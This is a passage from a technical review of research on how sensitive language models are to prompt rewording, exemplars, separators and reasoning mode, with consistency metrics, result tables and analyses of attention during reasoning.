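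For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was towards the top of the range for the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the originals may have leaked into the training data. A later re-evaluation, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), found a statistically significant difference between original and altered problems in only 8 of 20 models. It also found that the new problems tended to contain larger whole numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close to the originals. The larger numbers explained some or all of the decline in several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's drop was negligible, so the widely quoted declines are a poor guide to stronger models.

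### Familiar text, hard sentences or a changed question

Researchers usually offer one of three explanations when a model does worse on a reworded problem. The original text may have been in the model's training data, the new wording may be harder to process, or the rewording may have changed the question's meaning.

Before attributing a changed answer to the model, one has to check that the rewording kept the question the same. One original problem in Han and colleagues' test asks how much pure water to add to an acid solution. Their version with renamed variables asks for "pure liquid", which could also mean pure acid, though they don't remark on this. They had a person and a model check only 200 of the 6,000 rewordings (12 versions of each of 500 problems), and the two agreed on whether the logic was intact in 94% of cases. Meier and colleagues' results suggest that rewordings that change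 nested clauses are especially likely to be flawed, so some of the difficulty models seem to have with complex syntax may come from errors in the test. However, the weaker models stayed about as unstable on GSM8K under stricter checks, so flawed rewordings cannot explain all of the instability.

When questions were reworded, average accuracy on GSM8K fell in all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, but on TruthfulQA it rose in five of them. Familiarity with the original questions and flaws in the rewordings could each explain the GSM8K drop. Newly written problems could separate the two explanations. Neither the original nor the reworded version would have appeared in training, so a drop that persisted could not come from memory of the exact text.

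Wahle and colleagues found no sign that the more successful versions of an instruction were closer to text in a web collection of 350 billion tokens. This is only indirect evidence, because they searched a public collection instead of the models' training data, and an instruction is less likely than a famous benchmark problem to appear there word for word.

Han and colleagues found that splitting sentences lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and merging them lowered it by 3.3. If difficult sentences were the main problem, splitting them should have helped. For Llama 3 70B, Wahle and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance and how much a rewording changed an instruction's length, word order or vocabulary. These measures are crude, and a short sentence can still be hard to follow, but the results give little support to the idea that models fail mainly because the new wording is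 more complicated.

Flawed rewordings and a model's familiarity with the original questions could together explain much of the average drop in accuracy on maths problems. They don't explain as well why some answers change from wrong to right. Links between wording and answers, like those Shaib and colleagues produced, could change answers in either direction. So could uncertainty, if a model rates two answers so closely that any small change in wording can switch its choice.

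How much written reasoning could help depends on why the rewording changed the answer. A model might get past tangled phrasing by restating the problem, but it cannot recover a number that the rewording left out. Reasoning doesn't guarantee protection against the other causes either, since the models in Han and colleagues' experiment were already solving the problems step by step.

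## Experiments that add worked examples or reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting lengthens the exemplars and gets the model to reason. Other researchers have varied these two factors separately and tested whether models became less sensitive to wording. Nearly all of them compared answers or answer probabilities, so their results are evidence about claim (a) but rarely about claim (b).

### The effect of a first exemplar

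Two studies from 2024 found that a single exemplar already makes a model less sensitive to its prompt. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, calculated sensitivity from probabilities. Suppose a question has $N$ wordings, and the model responds to wording $x_j$ with $y_j$, which is $L_j$ tokens long. The sensitivity for that question is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{1}{L_j} \left| \log \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)} \right|$$

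Each term compares a response's probability under the wording that produced it with its probability under another wording. The POSIX index is the average of $\psi$ over all questions. It is zero if swapping the wording never changes a response's probability.

Suppose a model answers no to both wordings of the Maybelle question, with probability 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With natural logarithms, $\psi$ is 0.29, even though the answers agree. The index therefore detects instability that comparing answers would miss. For the same reason, a lower index does not necessarily mean that more answers agree.

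GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 20 rewordings of each MMLU question. The table gives the index for these rewordings when the prompt contains up to three exemplars.

| Exemplars | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.086 |

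Adding the first example lowered the index by a third to nearly four fifths. Adding the second and third left it unchanged or raised it very slightly.

Some of that fall in the index may come from tokens other than the answer. The models wrote five tokens in reply to each multiple-choice question, although the answer needs only a letter. With an exemplar to copy, a model can predict what comes after the letter, however the question is worded. Those extra tokens would then lower the index even if the probability of the letter varied as much as before.

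In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead compared whether results were right or wrong. Their PromptSensiScore is the share of pairs of prompts for the same question that get different results. It differs from pairwise disagreement only in that it never pairs a prompt with itself. If two of five prompts get the right result, six of the ten pairs differ, so the score is 0.6, whereas pairwise disagreement is 0.48.

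They wrote 12 prompt templates by hand. Some gave the model a role to play, and others added emotional encouragement. The question inside the template stayed the same, so the result concerns the wording around the question, not the wording of the question itself. They tested four Qwen 1.5 models, with 7 to 110 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of elementary science questions, using up to seven exemplars. Adding exemplars reduced sensitivity in all four models. The first exemplar reduced it most, and the larger models gained more from later exemplars than the smaller ones did. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell even though accuracy hardly rose.

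### The character between exemplars

Exemplars also add details that can affect the answer, such as the character that separates one exemplar from the next. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only this character, trying 30 options that included a line break, a comma and a hash sign. On MMLU, the accuracy gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B.

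Larger models were no less sensitive to the choice of separator. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between the best and worst separators was 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29.1 for the 8B version. GPT-4o's score on MMLU ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@". That range is somewhat misleading because the question mark is an outlier. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Scores for two separators that a user might plausibly choose would usually differ by much less than the full range.

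Adding exemplars did not stop scores from depending on how the exemplars were separated. Su and colleagues varied the number of exemplars from two to ten on Banking77, a classification task, and Llama 3.1 8B could still score anywhere from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated them. A line at the start of the prompt that named the separator did help. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. Perhaps the models had trouble detecting where one exemplar ended and the next began.

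Su and colleagues also measured input weighting in one test, where the model had to look up a key in a list of examples. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator, and what they call the correct key's "attention score" was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. They computed these scores by ablation, which means removing part of the input and recording how the output changes, so the scores are not attention weights or gradients. The experiment varied the separator, not the wording, but it is a rare case where researchers measured both answers and weighting, and both changed.

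These findings are compatible with the two studies from 2024. Chatterjee and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the prompt's layout. With one exemplar, Mistral 7B Instruct had an index of 1.387 for layout changes and only 0.085 for rewordings. An exemplar can make a model less sensitive to a question's wording while leaving it very sensitive to the prompt's format.

### Exemplars for models trained to reason

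The models in those studies had no reasoning mode. For newer ones, the available results concern accuracy instead of consistency, and they are mixed.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked solutions made reasoning models less accurate, even though the researchers chose solutions relevant to each problem. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, one solution lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. Some of the models had been trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the same style, so unfamiliarity with the style does not explain the losses.

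Exemplars may mainly show a capable model how to format its answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) corrected the format of the outputs before scoring them, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B then did best with no exemplars. Weaker models still benefited from seeing the steps. If exemplars mainly teach format, that would also explain why the first one made so much more difference than the second in 2024.

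*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) includes a case where exemplars helped. On the easier logic problems of the ProverQA benchmark, eight exemplars raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 2B from 63.7% to 78.6%. After the researchers altered all eight, the model still scored 79.8%, so the details of the exemplars seem to have mattered little.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models on four benchmarks with three prompting styles: the question alone, an instruction to reason, and exemplars that contained reasoning. No style was best for every model, and changing the style changed the ranking. Gemma 4 26B had the best overall result, 77.6%, with the question alone. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B reached 75.8% with exemplars. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures on maths problems occurred because the scoring program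 could not find a final answer in the response.

Users of current reasoning models therefore can't assume that an exemplar will help. These accuracy figures don't show whether one would make a model's answers more consistent across rewordings.

### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Faghih and colleagues avoided the complication of longer exemplars by switching reasoning mode on and off in six sizes of Qwen3. They concluded that reasoning improves both accuracy and consistency on average but does not eliminate sensitivity to rewording. The effect varies by benchmark. In this table of mismatch rates, each arrow goes from reasoning off to reasoning on.

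| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 → 28.4% | 21.9 → 20.0% | 17.7 → 12.5% | 23.3 → 11.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 → 13.7% | 23.1 → 17.7% | 11.4 → 7.2% | 11.9 → 1.6% |
| 4 billion | 20.3 → 18.8% | 19.0 → 10.9% | 5.7 → 3.8% | 7.3 → 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3 → 20.2% | 15.7 → 8.0% | 4.8 → 2.8% | 8.4 → 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 16.3 → 19.2% | 11.7 → 9.9% | 3.3 → 3.1% | 5.6 → 2.9% |
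| 32 billion | 15.0 → 20.5% | 13.7 → 9.5% | 4.1 → 3.1% | 6.2 → 2.1% |

On TruthfulQA and the two sets of maths problems, reasoning lowered the mismatch rate and raised accuracy at every model size. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 84.0% for the smallest model and from 94.2% to 95.4% for the largest.

On SimpleQA, the mismatch rate rose with reasoning for four of the six sizes. The benchmark tests knowledge of obscure facts, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Accuracy stayed at 5% or less with and without reasoning, but the models declined to answer at different rates. The smallest declined 90% of the original questions without reasoning and 38% with it. A model that nearly always declines is very consistent, so its mismatch rate can rise a lot when it starts answering more often.

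For the 8, 14 and 32 billion-parameter models, the rise on SimpleQA is less certain than it looks. Their pairwise disagreement, which gives the original wording no special weight, was 0.17 to 0.18 without reasoning and 0.17 to 0.19 with it, so reasoning seems to have made little difference to their consistency on this benchmark.

Some instability remained even where reasoning helped most. With reasoning on, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models solved every original MATH-500 problem but averaged about 97% across all wordings. On reworded GSM8K problems, the largest model failed 2.5% of those it had solved in the original wording and solved 15.9% of those it had failed (about seven problems).

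Flawed rewordings may explain part of this remainder, because rewording lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by about as much without reasoning (4.4 to 6.3 points) as with it (4.3 to 5.6 points).

The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the judges' labels left fewer questions to analyse when the models reasoned. On TruthfulQA, 388 questions remained for the largest model without reasoning and 275 with it. Second, the researchers ran each wording only once in this comparison, and a rounding error has more chances to change a long chain of reasoning than a short answer.

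### Agreement that comes from higher accuracy

A model that is right more often will also agree with itself more often, because there is usually one right answer and there are many wrong ones. Suppose a model gets each wording right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two wordings get different results if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, so the probability of disagreement is

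$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The disagreement rate is 0.42 at 70% accuracy and 0.095 at 95%. That rise in accuracy would therefore remove more than three quarters of the disagreement, even if the model were no better at recognising that two wordings mean the same thing.

Some questions are hard in any wording and others are easy in all of them, so actual disagreement is lower than the $2p(1-p)$ expected if errors were independent. Dividing actual disagreement by $2p(1-p)$ gives the share of the variance in results that lies within questions, the same quantity that Romanou and colleagues estimated. If reasoning made answers steadier than its effect on accuracy alone would, that share should fall.

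The following table applies this to the Qwen3 results on GSM8K, with accuracy averaged over all wordings. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Parameters | Average accuracy | Pairwise disagreement | Expected if independent | Actual as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.3 → 78.4% | 0.23 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.34 | 47 → 47% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4 → 85.4% | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 46 → 48% |
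| 4 billion | 85.6 → 90.9% | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.17 | 49 → 48% |
| 8 billion | 87.0 → 91.0% | 0.11 → 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.16 | 49 → 49% |
| 14 billion | 89.0 → 91.1% | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 46 → 43% |
| 32 billion | 88.9 → 90.5% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 46 → 47% |

The share is just under half in both modes, and rounding could explain the small differences. Reasoning reduced disagreement by about as much as its effect on accuracy would predict. The 4 billion-parameter model without reasoning matched the 1.7 billion-parameter model with it, as both had an average accuracy of about 85.5% and a pairwise disagreement of 0.12.

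If reasoning made models steadier on GSM8K only by making them more accurate, people using them still benefit, because they get conflicting answers less often. But the result then doesn't support the idea that reasoning also steadied how the models used the question.

Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. On MATH-500, so little disagreement remained with reasoning on (0.01 or 0.02 for all but the smallest model) that rounding makes the calculation unreliable. TruthfulQA has three possible labels, so the expected disagreement is one minus the sum of their squared shares. With reasoning on, actual disagreement fell from 35% to 21% of the expected figure for the 4 billion-parameter model, and this percentage also fell for every other size except the largest. This could be a gain beyond accuracy, but it could also come from the different sets of questions, since only 265 remained for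 the 4 billion-parameter model with reasoning on, compared with 384 without.

On GSM8K, when the smallest model got two wordings of a problem wrong, its two answers differed about 63% of the time without reasoning and about 44% of the time with it. Reasoning may have made even the mistakes more consistent. Alternatively, the problems the model still missed may have had ambiguous text or a mistaken answer key, which would lead to the same "wrong" answer each time.

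The clearest sign of a gain beyond accuracy comes from exemplars. In Zhuo and colleagues' ARC-Challenge result, sensitivity fell while accuracy barely changed. Since $2p(1-p)$ also barely changed, it can't account for the fall. However, the experiment changed the template instead of the question. The researchers also found that models were less sensitive to the prompt when they gave the correct answer a higher probability, so the exemplars may have reduced sensitivity by making the models more certain.

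### Ten pairs of moral questions

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested larger models than Qwen3 on questions without an agreed answer. Madur asked five models for yes-or-no verdicts on ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings, and asked three times per wording.

| Model | Pairs with the same verdict, instant mode | Pairs with the same verdict, thinking mode |
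|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 | 10 |

Reasoning did not increase agreement in any model, and in two models agreement fell by one pair. Ten pairs are far too few to tell whether that drop was more than chance. A model with a true agreement rate of 95% in both modes would score ten out of ten about 60% of the time and nine out of ten about 32% of the time. Even a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 69%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, a researcher would need roughly 430 pairs in each mode, if the two modes used separate pairs.

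Chance variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. Across the three runs of the same text, the verdict varied on up to seven of the study's 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Such variation could easily account for a single changed pair.

The five models also did very different amounts of reasoning. Madur chose a light reasoning setting for each, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Madur could not switch reasoning off completely for Gemini 3 Flash, so its two columns compare very little reasoning with slightly more.

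Another result in the same study points the other way. Ten further scenarios were each presented in three versions that differed in a personal detail such as nationality, age or occupation. With thinking on, three of the five models changed their verdict between versions less often, and none did so more often. DeepSeek V3.1 was inconsistent on three scenarios with thinking off and on one with it on. However, these versions changed the content of the scenarios and so were not rewordings, and the test again covered only ten scenarios.

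### When reasoning made results less steady

Other studies have found that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, where models score a robot's progress from images, Qwen3-VL 235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more sensitive to the wording of the instruction when they reasoned, while GPT-5.1 became less sensitive. The Qwen3-VL comparison used two separately trained versions of the model, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone. The Gemini 3 Flash comparison does not have that problem, because the same model ran with reasoning disabled and enabled.

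The type of task may partly explain the contrast with the maths results. In a maths problem, different chains of reasoning can correct themselves and arrive at the same number. Judging a robot's progress on its task offers no such fixed answer to converge on, so two chains that emphasise different parts of the scene can end in different scores. Larger models in the same family also tended to be more sensitive on this task, the opposite of what happened with Qwen3 on GSM8K.

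*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string. Qwen3.6 27B did worse with thinking on, scoring 0.819 with one exemplar, compared with 0.899 with thinking off. Thinking made no difference to Gemma 4 31B. The researchers suggest that written reasoning introduces variation in format, which does more harm than good on tasks the model can already do. If so, reasoning would be adding instability, but the accuracy scores don't test this explanation. Both results resemble the small rise in sensitivity that Lu and colleagues found with chain-of-thought prompting in 2023.

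### Training a model to compare wordings

Researchers can train a model to reason about a question's wording, instead of hoping that reasoning in general will make it steadier. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a test set from multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and maths in four existing benchmarks.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question, which gave three wordings including the original.
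2. Llama 3.1 8B answered each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time.
3. Choi counted a wording as solved only if the model was right in all eight orders.
4. A question entered the set if the model had solved one or two of its three wordings, but not if it had solved all or none.

By this strict standard, Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on 24% of the general-knowledge questions and 39% of the maths questions. Choi then fine-tuned three small models on part of the set. The training examples included a question and a rewording of it, with instructions to restate the question, reword it and check that the answer was still the same option.

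The consistency metric, XParaCon, starts with the model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question. It takes the standard deviation of those three numbers, averages it over all questions and converts the result to a logarithm:

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation})$$

A higher score means steadier results, and an increase of 1 means the average standard deviation has halved. The table gives both, before and after fine-tuning, on questions not used in training.

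| Model and questions | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 78.1 → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 0.22 → 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, general | 69.7 → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B, general | 80.2 → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8 → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4 → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
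| Qwen3 4B, maths | 94.2 → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 | 0.04 → 0.03 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. On maths, Llama's answers became more consistent even though its accuracy fell by more than five points. This looks like a consistency gain that accuracy doesn't explain, which the Qwen3 comparison lacked. Mistral became more accurate on maths but slightly less consistent.

Llama's gains are probably overstated, however, because Choi selected questions on which this model was inconsistent. Retraining changes which questions a model answers inconsistently, so Llama would look steadier on the selected questions even if it were no steadier overall. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen3 to select the questions, and their gains on general knowledge were much smaller. The published comparison is also with the original models. A control trained on the same questions without the instructions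 about rewording would show how much of the gain came from those instructions rather than from practice on that kind of question.

RoParQ also tested a larger model trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1. On the maths questions, it was slightly less accurate than Llama 3.1 405B (91.5% compared with 93.4%) but steadier, with an average standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 0.07. The same was true, by a smaller margin, on general knowledge. Accuracy does not explain the difference in steadiness, but the two models differ in far more than reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that training to reason helps with rewording in its own right.

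### Using rewordings to repair the reasoning

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, used rewordings to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. They built on the idea of a critical token, a word in the reasoning after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. In one of their examples, 7,000 of the 10,000 spectators at a basketball match are men, and the rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model first set out to find the number of women, counted all 3,000 remaining spectators as women, and arrived at 15,000 children. When the researchers replaced the critical token so that the model set out to find the number of *remaining* spectators, it got the right answer, 2,500.

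Finding such tokens by trial and error takes a great many attempts, so Shi and colleagues used rewordings as a shortcut.

1. The model rewords the question four times (three times for ARC-Challenge) and writes one chain of reasoning for the original.
2. It reads that same chain again after each reworded question. Wherever it would now have preferred a different next token, that position is a candidate.
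3. The method picks the position where the new favourite beats the original token by the widest margin in probability.
4. The model tries ten different tokens at that position and completes the reasoning from each, once for the original question and once for every rewording.
5. The final answer is the one from the original question that the reworded versions most often match.

The second step holds the reasoning fixed and changes only the question, like one half of the swap experiment described earlier. It locates the points where a new wording would have changed the reasoning. Shi and colleagues used it to repair individual solutions, but it could also measure how much of a model's sensitivity passes through its reasoning.

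The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 77.4% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 31.0% to 50.0% on MATH-500. Taking the most common answer from 48 separate attempts gave only 80.6% and 37.8%. The method also raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 30% to 40% with reasoning mode off.

Two control experiments with Llama 3.1 8B indicate where the gain came from. When the model branched at random positions instead of the weak points that the rewordings had exposed, accuracy on GSM8K was 82.1%. When it branched at those weak points but Shi and colleagues chose the final answer by an ordinary majority vote on the original wording, accuracy was 87.2%, one point below the full method. The rewordings were therefore much more useful for finding the weak points than for choosing between the answers.

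Agreement between wordings did help to identify right answers, though. In a test on GSM8K with five rewordings per question, more than 90% of the completions with a right answer matched the answer to at least one rewording, compared with about 30% of those with a wrong answer. Because some wrong answers also matched, a match doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

All of these results are accuracy scores, so they don't establish that two users who word the same question differently would get the same answer more often. On GSM8K and SVAMP, the extra computation also made the method take about six to eight times as long per question as writing a single chain of reasoning.

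## Measurements of attention during reasoning

Attention weights offer a second way to test claim (b), which so far rests on gradient scores. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 measured attention while models reasoned and answered, and they generally found that a model attends less to its input and more to its own text as it writes. Part of that change occurs because attention weights depend on the length of the text.

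### Adding up attention weights

To measure attention to a chosen set of prompt tokens, a researcher adds up one head's weights on those tokens at one step of the output. The researcher then averages these sums over all heads, layers and steps. If $C$ is the chosen set and $a_j^{(l,h,t)}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$, then

$$M = \frac{1}{TLH} \sum_{t} \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,h,t)}$$

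for $T$ steps, $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer.

Suppose the chosen tokens are "flips" and "not", and a tiny model has two layers with two heads each. These are invented weights for the step where the model answers "no".

| Head | "flips" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

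The average of the four sums is 0.25. If the model then writes a full stop and the average for that step is 0.15, the average over both steps is 0.20. Some researchers also divide by the number of chosen tokens, which would give 0.10 per token.

The effect of length comes from the way a head computes its weights. It first gives each available token a raw score $s_j$, then converts the scores with the softmax function:

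$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose a prompt has 34 tokens, and $e^{s_j}$ is 4 for "flips" and "not" and 1 for each of the other 32. The total is 40, so the two words together receive 8/40, or 0.20, of the attention. The model then writes 120 tokens of reasoning, each with a value of 1. The total rises to 160, and the two words' share falls by three quarters to 8/160, or 0.05, although no raw score has changed. They still receive 20% of the attention that remains on the prompt.

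Wu and colleagues guessed that a similar dilution affected their gradient scores, but for attention weights it follows from the formula. One can check for it by adding irrelevant text of a similar kind, as *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did with a neutral prompt.

In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked at the raw scores instead. They picked out key insights in models' reasoning about 60 competition problems and inserted blank filler between each insight and the answer, increasing the distance by up to 40%. In the last layer they examined, the raw score for the insight fell by 19.2% in Qwen3 8B and 3.3% in Gemma 4 31B. Distance therefore seems to matter in addition to dilution. The size of the effect is hard to judge, though, because softmax depends only on the differences between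 raw scores. If every score had fallen by the same amount, the attention weights would not have changed.

### Following instructions with and without reasoning

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured attention to investigate why reasoning made models worse at following instructions. One of their benchmarks, IFEval, has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. With chain-of-thought prompting, 13 of 14 models met fewer of the constraints. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed (90.6% to 90.2%). Models often planned the content carefully but neglected a simple constraint, or added something helpful that broke one.

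Scoring may account for some of the decline. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku it wrote after reasoning has no commas, but the result counts as a failure because the reasoning contains some.

To measure "constraint attention", the researchers proceeded as follows.

1. GPT-4o picked out the words in each prompt that stated a constraint.
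2. The model responded to the prompt twice, once directly and once after written reasoning.
3. At each step of the response, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads and over the constraint tokens.
4. They compared the averages for the two final answers, leaving out the steps at which the model wrote its reasoning.

In most cases, attention to the constraints during the answer was lower after reasoning. The published attention results come from two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, not from Llama 3 8B, which had the 16-point decline. The metric is not corrected for length, so the drop could come entirely from attention being spread over more tokens.

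Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to explain by dilution. Constraint attention dropped further on prompts where reasoning did harm than on those where it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. They found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions, which is evidence against longer reasoning in the harmful cases as the explanation. But the result is a correlation, and whatever led a model to neglect a constraint may also have lowered the model's attention to that constraint.

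Constraints also stay relevant for longer than the key words of a coin or maths question. A ban on commas applies until the last word of the answer, but the model no longer needs the "not" in a coin question once it has correctly written "one flip". Paying less attention to a coin or maths question near the end of the answer may therefore not reduce accuracy.

### More attention in failed answers

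Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that attention to constraints was higher in failed maths answers than in successful ones. They took problems that a model had already solved, then prompted it again with added constraints that its successful answer had already met, such as a minimum number of sentences. With these constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems and Qwen2.5 7B solved 86.5%. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

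The researchers compared successful and failed answers from seven models. Constraint attention was higher in the failures at most steps, and the gap grew towards the end of the response.

Their score adjusts for the length of the text. For each head, it takes the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of the attention, then divides the fraction of those tokens that belong to a constraint by the constraint tokens' share of the whole text. A score of 1 is the level expected by chance. If "flips" and "not" were the constraint tokens in the 34-token example, they would score 2.4 before the 120 tokens of reasoning and 2.1 after. The plain sum fell by three quarters, so this score removes most of the effect of length.

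| | Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Same prompt, with and without reasoning | Failed and successful answers to prompts with constraints |
| Meaning of success | Meeting the constraints | Solving the maths problem |
| Part of the response | Final answer | Whole response |
| Layers | Layers throughout the model | Last four |
| Correction for length | No | Yes |
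| Result | Larger drop in attention where reasoning did harm | Higher attention in failures |

The two results can both be true because the studies define success differently. Attending to a ban on commas helps a model avoid commas, but it doesn't help the model add up the crabs in a maths problem and may draw attention away from the numbers. The maths study also doesn't establish that attending to the instructions causes errors, since a model that is already failing at a problem might attend to them more as a result.

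Whether more attention to a set of tokens helps therefore depends on how useful those tokens are to the model at that point. Claim (b) concerns how steady the weighting is across wordings, whatever its level.

### From the question to the reasoning text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, measured where three small reasoning models direct attention while writing their final answers. DeepSeek had trained these Llama and Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. On 100 problems from MATH-500, the answer tokens attended most to other parts of the answer, with substantial attention to the reasoning and relatively little to the question.

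The researchers point out that the question may have received little attention only because it was short and far away. They also found that some heads in early layers spread their attention almost evenly, which gives any long stretch of text a larger share. Certain heads in the middle layers were less affected by length, and their attention followed the reasoning closely, moving from its beginning towards its end as the answer progressed.

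*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) linked the same forward movement to correct answers. Three annotators looked for an orderly pattern in 200 answers to GSM8K problems by the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. They all agreed on 197, finding the pattern in 159 of 171 correct answers and 3 of 26 wrong ones. In the orderly cases, attention also returned repeatedly to key points in the reasoning, such as the problem's conditions and the conclusion. Chen and colleagues counted only attention within the reasoning, so these conditions were the model's own restatement, which may differ from the user's wording.

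Two studies of other kinds of input found a similar shift. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to an image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the generated text kept rising. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained a model to solve graph problems using lists of numbers in place of written steps. About half of the model's first-layer attention went to the last of these lists, and 2.3% went to the tokens that described the graph's connections.

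Researchers disagree about how much attention models pay to the marker that closes the reasoning. *ThinkLess* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that deeper layers focus on this marker and suggests that it holds a compressed version of what came before it. The paper's published attention maps come from one GSM8K problem. Zhang and colleagues found very little attention to the same marker when they averaged over 100 problems, all layers and three models, including the one in those maps. This average is the stronger evidence, although it could hide a focus confined to a few heads.

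If a model shifts its attention towards its reasoning, its answer could depend less on the question's wording, provided that different wordings lead to the same steps. But the model can also carry an early mistake forward.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the smallest model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and give the result in the form Ar² + Br + C. The right answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model wrote in its reasoning that C was 0 and left the −24 out of its final answer. One of the middle-layer heads had attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term came to zero and could be ignored. The model seems to have confused that term with the constant, which it could have calculated from the −6 in the question.

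Attention at the final answer, like a gradient score, cannot show whether the model understood the question correctly. To study the effect of rewording, it would be more useful to measure attention while the model writes the steps that depend on the question, because an unfamiliar phrase can still mislead it at that point.

### Sparser attention from written steps

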